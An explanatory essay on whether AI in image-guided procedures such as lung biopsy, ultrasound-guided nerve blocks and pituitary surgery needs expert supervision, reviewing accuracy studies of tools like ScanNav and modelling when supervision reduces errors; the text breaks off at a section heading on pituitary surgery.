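# AI as decision support, not a substitute for clinicians, in image-guided procedures

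## What it means for an expert to supervise AI in an image-guided procedure

In an image-guided procedure, the operator steers instruments using ultrasound, X-ray, CT, MRI, endoscopic video or a navigation display. Examples include needle biopsies, nerve blocks, coronary stenting, colonoscopy and many treatments for tumours. The operator is the person who performs the procedure or is in charge of the machine performing it. Depending on the organ, that person is a radiologist, surgeon, anaesthetist or endoscopist.

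In image-guided procedures, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software trained on large collections of medical images. It has progressed less in these procedures than in reading scans. Friebe (2025), in *AI in radiology and interventions*, split four common workflows into 43 steps and assessed whether an AI solution was available for each step. He found one for 70% of the steps in MRI cancer screening, but only 36% of those in freezing a liver tumour under ultrasound. The ratings are his own judgement, after talks with two specialists for each workflow, so the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

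Most professional opinion holds that AI should serve as decision support, meaning that a qualified person weighs its output before acting and is free to reject it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) describes this as the prevailing view in radiology. The alternative is substitution, in which AI either does the expert's part itself or lets a less qualified person work without the expert. The dispute is over expert supervision, a safeguard in which a person qualified to do the procedure approves, watches or reviews what the AI does, or can stop it. Whether this safeguard is needed depends a good deal on the procedure.

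### A needle biopsy of the lung

Suppose a CT scan (an X-ray scan that shows the body in slices) shows a small nodule near the edge of a patient's lung, and doctors need tissue to tell whether it is cancer. A radiologist can pass a needle between the ribs to take a sample, using more CT scans to track the needle. AI can be used at every stage: selecting the patient, planning the procedure, guiding the needle and making the final check.

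The choice of patient matters because many people with a lung nodule should not have a biopsy. *Computed-Tomography-Guided Lung Biopsy* (Saggiante, Biondetti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual rules. Nodules under 8 mm mostly call for follow-up scans, and a biopsy should not be done if the patient does not consent, there is no safe route to the nodule, or the patient has a clotting disorder that doctors cannot correct. *Artificial intelligence in interventional radiology* (Glielmo, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses facts available before the patient comes to hospital to predict pneumothorax, a leak of air into the chest that can collapse the lung. Its area under the curve was 0.913, which means that, given one patient who had a pneumothorax and one who did not, the model will assign the higher risk to the patient who had it about 91 times in 100. The model does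 not measure how much risk a diagnosis is worth to a particular patient.

Next the radiologist plans a route that crosses as little healthy lung as possible and avoids large vessels and the fissures between the lobes. *Rapid Path Planning Algorithm for Percutaneous Rigid Needle Biopsy* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that outlines the anatomy on the CT images and works out where the needle should enter. Its outlines had an average Dice score of 0.91 against the reference outlines, where 1 is complete overlap. The program was designed to be fast because the path becomes invalid if the patient moves while it is being computed. However, a review of the robotic literature, *Robot-assisted biopsy a bibliometric analysis of global trends, hotspots, and emerging frontiers* (Liu, Li and Liu, 2026), reports that in the first human study of one lung-biopsy robot, the formula for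 ranking candidate paths still needed work before it could enter routine use.

The radiologist then advances the needle in stages and takes a small CT scan after every adjustment, usually stepping out of the room while the scanner runs. Software could also help with this step. For bone biopsies under live X-ray, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Musculoskeletal Interventions* describes programs that identify the lesion and nearby nerves and vessels, lay the planned path over the live image, track the needle and warn the operator when it strays. An overlay is the set of colours or labels that software draws on a live medical image to mark anatomy.

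The radiologist checks a final scan for bleeding and pneumothorax, and the patient then stays under observation for an hour or two before a chest X-ray. AI might confirm at this point, or earlier, that the needle tip is in the right place. *Human–AI Interaction in Interventional Radiology* (Mariotti, Cacioppa and colleagues, 2026) reviews the specialty, which uses imaging to guide needles and catheters for treatment and sampling. The review found no clinically validated system that could confirm the tip's position in real time, consistently and to within a millimetre, in routine practice.

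### How a procedure differs from a scan

A radiologist who reads a finished scan has the whole image and some time to study it, and a colleague can also look if doubt remains. Breast-screening programmes rely on this. Kocak and Cuocolo describe a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations in which AI served as the second reader when it agreed with the first human reader, and a second human read the images when it did not. This arrangement maintained screening performance and reduced the number of cases that needed a second human reading by up to 87%. It works because the second reader can look at the images later.

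An operator placing a needle in the chest has much less opportunity for this kind of supervision. Each check scan covers only a small volume around the needle, and conventional CT provides no images while the needle is moving. The target also moves, most of all in the lower lobes, and some patients cannot hold their breath at the same point twice. The operator makes decisions in seconds. Mariotti and colleagues warn that even a slight delay in an AI output can make it useless during needle placement, and that surplus information adds to the load on an operator who is already doing several things at once.

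These conditions also make the software harder to build. Glielmo and colleagues explain that diagnostic radiology produces images in standard formats, whereas images from a procedure depend heavily on the operator, their preferred route and the devices in the room. Training data are therefore scarcer and less uniform.

The largest difference is in the harm an error can cause. Most harm from a lung biopsy is mild or treatable. In the literature that Saggiante and colleagues reviewed, pneumothorax followed 12–45% of biopsies, but only 2–15% of biopsies led to a chest tube. Air embolism, in which air enters a vein in the lung and travels to the heart or brain, is rare but far worse, and about one in five patients who develop symptoms from it dies. A case in *Systemic arterial air embolism following computed tomography (CT)-guided percutaneous lung biopsy* shows how little time there may be.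 A 71-year-old woman coughed after the second pass of the needle. The operator withdrew the needle under a water seal to keep air out, and a scan immediately afterwards showed a small pneumothorax and minor bleeding. Five minutes later she had weakness in her face and the left side of her body.

### Two kinds of substitution and four forms of supervision

People who argue about AI "replacing" the expert often mean different things, one of which is a machine that carries out a step itself. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Medical robot steers needle through living lung* (2023) reports an experiment in which a robot steered a flexible needle by itself through living lung tissue to a target while avoiding anatomical obstacles. Ron Alterovitz, who led the project, told the engineering magazine Tech Briefs that a physician picked the target on a CT scan, software computed the plan, and an operator guided a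 bronchoscope (a tube with a camera) down the airways and pierced the lung tissue before the robot took over. The robot therefore did one hard step in a procedure that people had set up. A later review by Alterovitz and two colleagues is also cautious. The University of Utah's *Is there a place for AI in placing medical needles* summarizes the review's case as one for narrowly defined workflows with human verification built in.

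A robot can assist in a procedure without replacing the physician's judgement. Hiraki, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of robotic versus manual needle insertion for CT-guided intervention*, randomised 22 biopsy patients to needle insertion by a robot that a physician controlled remotely or by a physician's hand. The needle missed its target by an average of 4.8 mm with the robot and 7.0 mm by hand. Because the trial was so small, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.7 mm in the robot's favour to 0.4 mm against it, so the trial shows that the robot was no worse but not whether it was better. The physicians received no measurable radiation while using the robot. They still chose the path, watched the images and decided when the tip was in place, so the robot took over only the handling of the needle. Robotics researchers describe how much of a task a robot does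 itself by its autonomy level, which ranges from following the operator's hand to acting without a human.

Replacing clinicians can also mean that a less qualified person does the procedure with AI's help and no expert takes part. Experience matters a lot in lung biopsy. Saggiante and colleagues cite a pneumothorax rate of 17% for experienced radiologists and 30% for less experienced ones, and *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, from the thoracic society of Australia and New Zealand, also lists inexperience as a risk factor. In the first human study of the lung-biopsy robot, according to Liu and colleagues' review, the median procedure time fell from 61.4 to 30.5 minutes as operators gained practice, and operators of differing experience improved to a similar degree. These results are encouraging about the learning curve, but they are not evidence that a novice could work alone, because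 the job includes knowing when to draw air out of the chest, insert a drain or abandon the procedure.

This arrangement is easy to overlook because a human is present throughout. It would satisfy a rule that requires only "a human in the loop", even if that person could not tell a good needle path from a bad one.

Supervision varies as much as substitution does, and the biopsy shows four forms of it. The expert can approve the path before the needle goes in, which guards against a bad plan but not against a patient who moves afterwards. The expert can also watch during the procedure and catch a drifting needle, provided the next image arrives before the needle does damage. Being able to stop the needle helps only if stopping is safe, and holding a needle still through the lining of a breathing lung carries its own risk. Review afterwards lets the radiologist find a pneumothorax and treat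 it on the spot, but it came too late for the woman with the air embolism.

### The case for supervision

The argument that AI in these procedures needs an expert supervisor usually rests on some mix of four premises:

1. AI will meet anatomy that its makers did not train it on.
2. The operator knows things that the image does not show.
3. Someone must answer to the patient for what happens.
4. A qualified person catches enough of the machine's errors to make the supervision worthwhile.

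The claim that AI can handle unfamiliar anatomy badly has good support. Mariotti and colleagues note that most models in interventional radiology come from retrospective data at a single hospital, and that performance may drop with different scanners, protocols or patients. Motion and metal instruments make performance worse. Larger and more varied datasets will probably reduce the problem, but they don't help a patient whose anatomy the current version handles badly.

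Operators also know more than the image shows. They have talked to the patient and may know, for example, that he coughs when he lies flat or that he could not hold his breath on the practice run. They also respond to how the procedure is going. Present AI systems generally lack this knowledge, though some of it could eventually be given to them as input.

Answerability is a different sort of reason. Kocak and Cuocolo define physician-in-the-loop design as one in which imaging professionals keep both oversight and final responsibility for decisions to which AI has contributed. The two can come apart. A doctor who signs for a result without any real chance of catching a mistake is answerable all right, but the patient is no safer for it. (Which duties the law attaches to whom is a question of its own.)

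The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is empirical. We can't work out how many machine errors a radiologist notices with a needle in the patient's lung by reflecting on medical responsibility. The literature tends to assume the answer. Friebe, for instance, did not label a step suitable for automation if it involved high-stakes changes under uncertainty, and by default he put such steps in the group where a clinician remains the decision-maker. This is a prudent sorting rule, but it means that his conclusion that AI will augment human experts without replacing them follows partly from his definitions.

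Kocak and Cuocolo give a more direct reason for optimism. Human and AI errors overlap only in part, so each party can in principle catch what the other misses. Human errors in reading images often come from slips of perception, fatigue or distraction, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar data or missing context. They cite a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. With AI assistance, the readers' sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. This is good evidence that AI helps readers, but it does not show how often readers catch the AI's errors, which is what expert supervision depends on. The study also tested image reading, not performing a procedure.

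### A simple model of errors caught and errors introduced

A supervisor can do harm as well as good. An override is the supervisor's rejection of an AI output, whether the output was wrong or right, and rejecting a right one puts an error where there was none. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. The error that remains under supervision is then

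*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

where the first term counts the machine errors that slip through and the second the errors that the supervisor introduces. Suppose the supervisor catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs.

| Machine error rate | Errors that slip through | Errors from wrong overrides | Error under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.60% | 0.49% | about 1.1% |
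| 1% | 0.20% | 0.50% | about 0.70% |
| 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.50% | about 0.56% |

Supervision lowers the error rate only when the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce. This requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *o* is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. With the values of *c* and *o* used here, supervision helps only if the machine's error rate is above about 0.62%. The same supervisor removes nearly two thirds of the errors when the machine errs 3% of the time, but nearly doubles them when it errs 0.3% of the time.

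The same calculation shows why the supervisor's qualifications matter. If a less qualified supervisor catches 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, the final error rate is about 4.0%, higher than the AI's 3% when it runs alone.

The model's least plausible assumption is that every error does equal harm. In a biopsy, a wrong override may lead to one extra scan, while a missed machine error may put the needle into an artery. If a wrong override does a tenth of the harm of a machine error, supervision reduces total harm even for the 0.3% machine, and the break-even point drops to roughly 0.06%. A wrong override could also do more harm than a machine error, for example if the supervisor rejects a correct warning and continues.

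The model also treats every rejected correct output as a new error and assumes that the supervisor corrects every caught error in time, which is optimistic in a moving lung. It holds *c* and *o* fixed whatever the machine is like, which there are reasons to doubt. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, lowers *c*, and it may well grow as errors become rare and the operator stops expecting them. Experiments with surgeons and live anatomy labels test for this bias. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after working with automation, would lower *c* over the years. Algorithmic aversion, Kocak and Cuocolo's term for the habit of ignoring AI output out of mistrust or after a bad experience, raises *o*.

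The formula compares AI with and without a supervisor. Whether either does better than an expert working without AI depends on the expert's own error rate, which the formula does not include.

### How clinicians use AI at present

Mariotti and colleagues describe three ways interventional radiologists respond to AI outputs. In acceptance, the operator uses the output directly in the decision, typically because it is clear and matches what they expected. In rejection, the operator disregards the output because it conflicts with clinical judgement, comes without a visible explanation or fits poorly into the work. Mariotti and colleagues consider the third pattern, negotiated integration, the most common. Here the operator treats the output as one consideration among several and adjusts it based on the patient's anatomy, the course of the procedure and past experience. For example, a radiologist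 might keep the proposed entry point but change the angle.

This is decision support much as its advocates describe it, but it fits the model above only loosely, since an operator who adjusts a path has neither accepted nor overridden it. However, if operators accept what confirms their expectations and reject what contradicts them, an error that human and machine share will go unnoticed, and operators will be most likely to ignore a correct output when it could have saved them from a mistake. The three patterns describe how operators behave but don't measure how often they are right.

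The evidence behind the account is also thin. It comes from a narrative review with no formal systematic method, and several of the representative studies it tabulates did not assess how operators used the software. According to the review, most applications in interventional radiology remain experimental, retrospective, or tested only in preclinical settings, such as on phantoms (artificial models of the body). Few prospective studies have looked at complication rates, procedure time or technical success.

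In the studies that did involve real patients, error rates were well above the range in which supervision would be harmful under the model. One program in the review's table searches for the arteries that feed a liver tumour, so that the radiologist can block them. In a retrospective test on 74 patients with 114 such arteries, it found 90.4% of the arteries, and 90.4% of its marks were correct. At an error rate of about 10%, even an inattentive radiologist who caught one error in ten would do more good than harm, provided that wrong overrides stayed at 0.5%. Missed arteries are probably harder to catch than false marks, since there is no mark on the screen to query. The program also failed more often in complex cases and in patients who had had the treatment before, and in both the radiologist may also find the arteries harder to trace.

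## Nerve blocks: coloured anatomy on the ultrasound screen

A nerve block numbs part of the body by placing local anaesthetic around the nerves that serve it. Before hand surgery, for example, an anaesthetist can inject around the nerves in the armpit, and the patient may then avoid a general anaesthetic and need fewer opioids afterwards. Most anaesthetists now guide the needle by ultrasound, and companies have developed software that colours in the anatomy on the image. This software has strengthened the argument that blocks shouldn't require an expert because experts are so few that most patients who could have a block never get one.

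The anaesthetist slides the probe over the skin until the screen shows the standard view for that block, then picks out the nerve and the structures near it. They insert the needle, ideally keeping its tip in view all the way, then inject and watch the fluid spread around the nerve or along the sheet of tissue (the fascial plane) that the nerve runs in. The images are grey and often ambiguous. An artery and a vein can both look like dark circles, and the anaesthetist tells them apart partly by the artery's pulse. *The Advances and Utility of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Regional Anesthesia* (Karmakar, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trainee takes years to learn to do all this safely alone.

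A misplaced needle can injure the nerve, pierce the lining of the lung and cause a pneumothorax, or enter the lining of the abdomen. It can also deliver the drug into a blood vessel, which carries it to the brain and heart, where it can be fatal. Such events are uncommon. Gjesteby, Carruthers and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Tracking of Neurovascular Features Toward Semi-Automated Ultrasound-Guided Peripheral Nerve Blocks*, cite a study of 2,735 patient encounters with one major complication and nine minor ones, about 0.4%. Blocks that don't work well are much more common. In another study they cite, 11.3% of patients needed further pain relief or a general anaesthetic because the block was inadequate.

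### How ScanNav colours the image

ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block, made by the Cardiff company Intelligent Ultrasound, takes the live picture from an ordinary ultrasound machine and displays a coloured copy on a second screen. Nerves appear in yellow, arteries in red, muscles in green and the lining of the lung in purple. The machine's own screen still shows the plain image, so the operator can compare the two.

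The software uses a U-Net, a type of neural network that sorts every pixel of an image into a category. The first half of the network shrinks the frame in stages, which helps it recognise what is in the image but loses detail about exactly where things are. The second half enlarges the frame again, and direct links between matching stages of the two halves restore that detail. The company trained its models on more than 800,000 ultrasound images, each paired with a copy on which the relevant structures were coloured in. The models do not learn during use, so if one handles a certain kind of anatomy badly, it will probably keep doing so until the company releases a new version.

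ScanNav helps clinicians find and read the ultrasound view, but it does not recommend where to put the needle or when to inject. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2022, and the decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block* page, limits it to preparation before the needle goes in. Nerveblox, a rival product, is the same kind of aid, and its clearance, also listed by Innolitics, rules out use during needle insertion.

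### Where the overlay makes its mistakes

*Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* (Bowness, Burckett-St Laurent and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of ScanNav's accuracy. Four experts scanned 40 healthy volunteers on both sides of the body for nine blocks, producing 720 recordings. They scanned without the software, and the team added the colours afterwards. Three other experts then watched each recording beside its coloured copy and judged whether the colour on each important structure was right. They reached a majority view on 1,624 of the 1,680 structures and judged the overlay correct on 1,519 of those 1,624, or 93.5%.

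The errors were of two kinds. In this study a false positive was a colour in the wrong place, and a false negative was a structure that was visible but left uncoloured. There were 48 false positives and 57 false negatives. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures the wrong way round, and Karmakar and colleagues repeat the mistake in their review.) They were very unevenly spread:

| Block | Structures judged | False positives | False negatives |
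|---|---|---|---|
| Interscalene (side of the neck) | 153 | 2 (1.3%) | 7 (4.6%) |
| Upper trunk (side of the neck) | 77 | 4 (5.2%) | 3 (3.9%) |
| Supraclavicular (above the collarbone) | 236 | 2 (0.8%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| Axillary (armpit) | 385 | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (2.1%) |
| Erector spinae (beside the spine) | 152 | 0 | 17 (11.2%) |
| Rectus sheath (front of the abdomen) | 154 | 5 (3.2%) | 0 |
| Suprainguinal fascia iliaca (above the groin) | 151 | 33 (21.9%) | 3 (2.0%) |
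| Adductor canal (thigh) | 156 | 0 | 15 (9.6%) |
| Popliteal sciatic (behind the knee) | 160 | 1 (0.6%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| All nine | 1,624 | 48 (3.0%) | 57 (3.5%) |

One block accounts for 33 of the 48 false positives. In the other eight together, the overlay put a colour in the wrong place for 15 of 1,473 structures, or about 1%. An anaesthetist who knew only the 3% average would trust the software too much above the groin and perhaps too little in the armpit. The false negatives also cluster, with 32 of the 57 in the blocks beside the spine and in the thigh. An expert's attention is therefore worth far more in some blocks than in others, and a hospital could reasonably set its rules for supervision block by block. (Even the most accurate block, above the collarbone, had a combined error rate of 1.7%, which is over the break-even point in the earlier model of supervision.)

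The FDA authorised the software for all nine blocks even though its own 2022 summary reports the 21.9% for the weak block. When the company later applied to add a tenth block, the clearance document, FDA (2023), gave the pass mark as less than 5% misidentification of safety-critical structures and described this as the standard used for the original device. The 21.9% covers every structure assessed in the block, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The new femoral nerve block passed easily, with 2 misidentifications in 183 scans.

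The reviewers in the validation study also thought the colours would reduce the risk of nerve injury in 62.9% of cases and of block failure in 81.2% of scans, and would increase either risk in fewer than 2%. These opinions deserve much less weight than the accuracy figures, because nobody inserted a needle and so there were no injuries or failures to count. They also fit poorly with the reviewers' own judgements of accuracy. For the fascia iliaca block, the reviewers thought the overlay would reduce the risk of failure in 78 of 80 scans, although it had misplaced more than a fifth of the structures. Some of the misplaced colours may have been close enough to be useful, but the reviewers may also have been rating how much they liked the software overall.

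Bowness and colleagues acknowledge that even ultrasound itself has not been shown to make nerve injury less frequent, so we can't assume that colouring the anatomy on the image does. The company funded the study, its chief technical officer was an author, and several other authors had advised the company. The paper declares all of this, and the uneven results in the table don't seem promotional, but independent replication would be useful.

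### How well experts agree with one another

An expert can correct the overlay only if they know better than the software where the nerve is. Bowness, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, tested this by asking 19 experts to outline 100 structures on 30 of the validation scans. The average overlap between pairs of experts, measured by Dice score, was 0.88 for arteries but only 0.48 for nerves. The nerve score was only a little better than the 0.41 between the software and the experts. The team had checked that each scan showed a suitable view and no atypical anatomy, so the scans were not especially hard.

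Experts agreed least about the radial nerve, one of four that the anaesthetist looks for in the armpit. Their average agreement score was 0.21 and the median was zero, so in about half of the comparisons the two outlines did not overlap, and at least one was in the wrong place. A low score can exaggerate disagreement about something as small as a nerve, and in practice an anaesthetist can move the probe and follow the nerve along the arm.

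When reviewers in the validation study saw the software's colour on the radial nerve in these scans, they judged it correct 11 times out of 13. These experts mostly could not agree on where to draw the nerve, but they were fairly ready to approve a suggestion. They may have applied a looser standard, since they were asked whether the colour identified the nerve, not whether its edges were exact. They may also have deferred to a mark that was already there, a form of automation bias. The results don't show which explanation is right. An expert's approval is therefore weaker evidence that the overlay is right than it seems, at least for nerves, though experts are a good check for arteries.

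### What the overlay does for people who are not experts

If software agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, it could plausibly bring a less experienced anaesthetist closer to expert standard. Bowness, Macfarlane and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning*, tested this with 21 anaesthetists who were not experts in nerve blocks. After two hours of teaching, each performed six scans on healthy volunteers, alternating between ScanNav and plain ultrasound. An expert watched and judged whether they had found the correct view, then asked them to point out the structures in it.

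Non-experts found the correct view in 56 of 62 scans with ScanNav (90.3%) and in 47 of 62 without it (75.8%, although the figure printed in the paper is 75.1%). They correctly identified 188 of 212 structures with it (about 89%) and 161 of 208 without it (77%). Scans took about 75 seconds either way. The improvement in accuracy is substantial, and it is in the part of the task that the authors consider a limiting step for non-experts.

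The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. The assessors could see whether the anaesthetist was using ScanNav, and the anaesthetists could look at the coloured screen while they named the structures, so the test partly measured whether they could copy labels from one screen to the other. The 126 scans came from only 21 people scanning three bodies, so they are less informative than 126 independent scans. The experts' overall ratings of performance did not differ significantly with and without ScanNav. Even with the overlay on, the anaesthetists got about one structure in nine wrong, which is a high rate for someone about to insert a needle on their own.

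A more recent trial found less benefit. In *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomised 21 trainees at a Shanghai hospital to learn the ultrasound view behind the knee with or without WiNerve, a different colouring program. Each trainee scanned 15 volunteers over three weeks. A scan counted as successful if the image was clear and the trainee named all five target structures correctly.

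| Scans | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 64% | 67% |
| 6–10 | 96% | 93% |
| 11–15 | 98% | 98% |

Neither group did significantly better in any phase, and in the last five scans the trainees without AI were slightly faster. Wang and colleagues also plotted a learning curve, which adds up each group's failures in excess of a 2% benchmark. According to a smooth curve fitted to these totals, performance stabilised at about 12 scans with AI and about 18 without it. The figure of 18 is an extrapolation, because nobody performed that many scans. Given this and the similar success rates, it would be unwise to conclude that AI made anyone learn faster.

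The trainees certainly preferred it. The AI group was more satisfied with the course, and all ten gave their confidence the maximum score of 5, against an average of 4.5 in the other group. Their debriefings were also about three minutes shorter, which matters in a department with few teachers. Still, higher confidence without higher accuracy is a mixed blessing in people who will soon be holding needles. The AI group also had the program on for all 15 scans, so the trial does not show whether they could find the nerve without it. (Loss of skill among doctors who have already learned a task is a separate problem, which has been studied in colonoscopy.)

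The two trials are compatible. In the first, participants attempted each of several blocks once, while in the second they practised a single block, with feedback, until almost everybody could do it. An overlay may help most when someone attempts an unfamiliar block, and its advantage may disappear after ten scans with a good teacher. If so, it is more useful to occasional operators than to trainees, but occasional operators are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

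Neither trial involved a needle, and the evidence closest to patient outcomes is thin. Dost, Turan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, describe a randomised simulation study in which anaesthesia assistants trained with a nerve-recognition program caused less paraesthesia, the tingling that can mean a needle has touched a nerve. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence‐assisted ultrasound‐guided regional anaesthesia*, cites another study in which one patient in the AI group and seven in the control group reported complications, and operators in the AI group adjusted the needle's track less often. Eight patients with complications are too few to support much of a conclusion. Dost and colleagues see these tools as mainly useful for training at present, and do not think they can replace expert judgement in complex or anatomically difficult cases.

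### The access argument

The comparisons so far are between the overlay and an expert or an unaided anaesthetist, but many patients have neither. Bowness and colleagues state, citing a 2020 article, that most patients having surgery suitable for a nerve block are not offered one, and they name the supply of trained specialists as one limit. On this view, a non-expert using AI should often be compared with no block at all. Requiring an expert for every block would then protect patients who receive a block without helping the larger number who don't.

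I think this is the best argument against a blanket requirement for expert supervision, and it holds even if AI isn't as good as an expert. Suppose non-specialists with AI had three times the complication rate found in the study of 2,735 encounters. About 1.1% of their patients would have a complication, and most of these complications would be minor if the proportion of minor ones stayed the same. For somebody in severe pain whose alternative is a large dose of opioids, that could easily be a risk worth taking. The threefold increase is hypothetical, and no trial has measured the real difference.

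The strength of the argument depends on the patient's alternatives. A healthy person having a knee replaced in a city hospital can have a general anaesthetic and other pain relief, so the block improves on care that is already acceptable. A soldier with a shattered leg, hours from a surgeon, has much worse options, so a risk that is hard to justify for the knee patient can be reasonable for the soldier.

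Whether an overlay helps also depends on why patients go without nerve blocks. If few doctors can read the ultrasound image, an overlay addresses the problem directly. But Karmakar and colleagues describe a study of 520 blocks performed by six trainees, in which the two most common errors were advancing the needle without seeing it and moving the probe by accident. Both happen at a later stage of the procedure than ScanNav is authorised for. Software that only labels anatomy would not change the rate of these errors, and might increase their total number if it encouraged inexperienced people to attempt more blocks.

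Regulators and the company have described the intended user differently. In Europe, according to AuntMinnie's *Intelligent Ultrasound secures CE Mark for ScanNav Anatomy*, the company presented the software as help for professionals who perform these procedures less often. The FDA's summary instead requires the user to be, or be supervised by, an anaesthesiologist who can perform the blocks independently, and the qualifications it lists include advanced training and regular teaching. It names use by people without expertise as a risk to health, but the only safeguard it lists against this risk is labelling, so the rule depends on hospitals to provide the expert. The label must also warn against over-reliance on the output.

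The phrase "under the supervision of" allows for a compromise in which one specialist oversees several less experienced colleagues, each working with an overlay. The specialist could then reach more patients without leaving any of them to a novice alone. The FDA's summary offers a little support for this, reporting that 13 of 15 experts in a simulated trial found that ScanNav helped them supervise and train others. That result reflects the experts' opinions of the device, and a trial that counted how many trainees one expert can safely oversee would be more useful.

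### A device that finds the aiming point

Gjesteby and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Army Institute of Surgical Research, want to go much further than labelling anatomy. They are developing a handheld device that would let medics and other non-specialists perform a femoral nerve block, which numbs the front of the thigh, on the battlefield or in an ambulance. Eventually a motor would insert the needle. So far the team has built and tested the software that calculates where the needle should go.

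The operator puts the device on the groin and moves it as the display directs. The software looks for the femoral artery, the femoral vein and the fascia iliaca, the layer of tissue around the nerve. It outlines the fascia, takes the centre of the outline as the aiming point and guides the operator until the device is lined up with it. The software then shows a green box if this point is at least 1 mm from the edge of the artery. Otherwise, the operator has to reposition the device.

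The team trained the software on 55,455 images from 20 pigs and tested it on eight live pigs. In 59 of 60 attempts (98.3%), the operator lined the device up within the three-minute limit, taking about 40 seconds on average. It worked about as well after the pigs had lost a lot of blood, which matters because the device is meant for trauma.

In the 98.3% figure, a success meant that the operator had lined the device up with the point the software had calculated. No anaesthetist had to agree that the point was a good place for a needle, so an attempt could count as a success even if the software had chosen a poor one. The software's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.91 against outlines prepared with expert help, which is some separate evidence that they are good. But it found the fascia less reliably than the artery or the vein, especially when pressure from the probe squashed the fascia.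 This layer seems to be hard for software to find, since the fascia iliaca is also one of the two structures assessed in ScanNav's weakest block. The comparison is only suggestive, because that block targets a different site and ScanNav is different software.

We can also learn little about novices from the live tests, because only two operators took part. Earlier rounds on pig tissue had included engineers and animal technicians as well as clinicians, but the team kept only the two fastest users for the later tissue rounds. In ten of the live attempts, the operator switched to a different way of calculating the aiming point because the outline was unreliable or missing. Someone therefore had to supervise the software, noticing the problem and knowing how to respond. A frightened medic with a day's training might not manage this, though the team hopes that better software will make the switch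 unnecessary.

Gjesteby and colleagues state that they put no needle into any of the pigs as part of the test, and they describe finding the aiming point as one step in a longer procedure. The remaining steps are probably harder. The needle tip can slip out of the ultrasound picture, and the nerve can be difficult to see until fluid surrounds it. Someone must also decide, without help from the software, whether the patient should have a block at all. In an injured leg, for example, a block may mask the pain that warns of dangerous pressure building up in the muscles.

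For the access argument, the pig study is a promising start on one step. It supports the claim that software can quickly get a non-specialist to a plausible spot, but it doesn't yet justify letting that person carry on alone.

### Experts who look at the images later

Researchers have tried to extend access to heart and lung ultrasound in a different way. AI guides a nurse or another novice in moving the probe until it has recorded the standard views, and an expert reads the recordings later. This saves the expert's time but still relies on their judgement. As with the second reading of mammograms, the images don't have to be read immediately. If a recording is poor, the nurse can usually repeat it, and the patient loses only some time.

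A non-specialist could find the view for a nerve block, freeze it and send it to an expert, who would confirm the nerve and nearby vessels before anyone picked up a needle. For checking the view, an expert in another building may be nearly as useful as one in the room. This would catch some errors like those in the 2022 trial, in which non-experts got roughly one view in ten wrong even with ScanNav. It would also let the expert concentrate on blocks where the overlay is weak.

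The person holding the probe has more to go on than the reviewers in the validation study, who worked from recordings. Bowness and colleagues accept that the reviewers might have judged some structures differently if they had been present for the scan. The reviewers could also pause and replay each clip, which is harder to do when a patient is waiting. Experts agree poorly about nerves, so a second opinion on a frozen image will sometimes be wrong.

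Once the needle is moving, a remote expert would have to watch a live feed, notice the tip drifting and warn the operator before they pushed further. Complications need someone at the bedside, because local anaesthetic that enters the bloodstream can cause a seizure or stop the heart within minutes. Whoever gave the injection has to recognise the reaction and begin treatment. The operator may not need to be a specialist in nerve blocks, since emergency doctors already treat seizures and cardiac arrest. A hospital that wants non-specialists to perform blocks could therefore begin with staff who have those skills, and use remote experts to check the ultrasound view.

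## Pituitary surgery: live anatomy labels and the surgeon's trust in them

Non-specialists stand to gain most from coloured anatomy in nerve blocks, but nobody proposes that they remove pituitary tumours. A neurosurgeon who knows the anatomy is present throughout that operation, so it tests how well an expert can catch an overlay's errors.

The pituitary gland controls many of the body's hormones. It sits behind the nasal cavity and just beneath the optic nerves, with a carotid artery, one of the brain's main blood supplies, on either side. A tumour there can press on the optic nerves and blind the patient. Surgeons usually pass an endoscope up the nose, open the sella (the bony hollow that holds the gland), cut the membrane behind the bone and remove the tumour. If they open the bone too far to one side, they can tear a carotid artery, which may cause a stroke or kill the patient.

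The landmarks are subtle bumps in the bone that vary between patients, and large tumours and earlier operations distort them. Surgeons already have two aids. A navigation display shows an instrument's position on a scan taken before the operation, but the scan can't show how tissue has shifted since. A Doppler probe detects blood flowing in a hidden artery, but using it interrupts the operation.

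### The London operation

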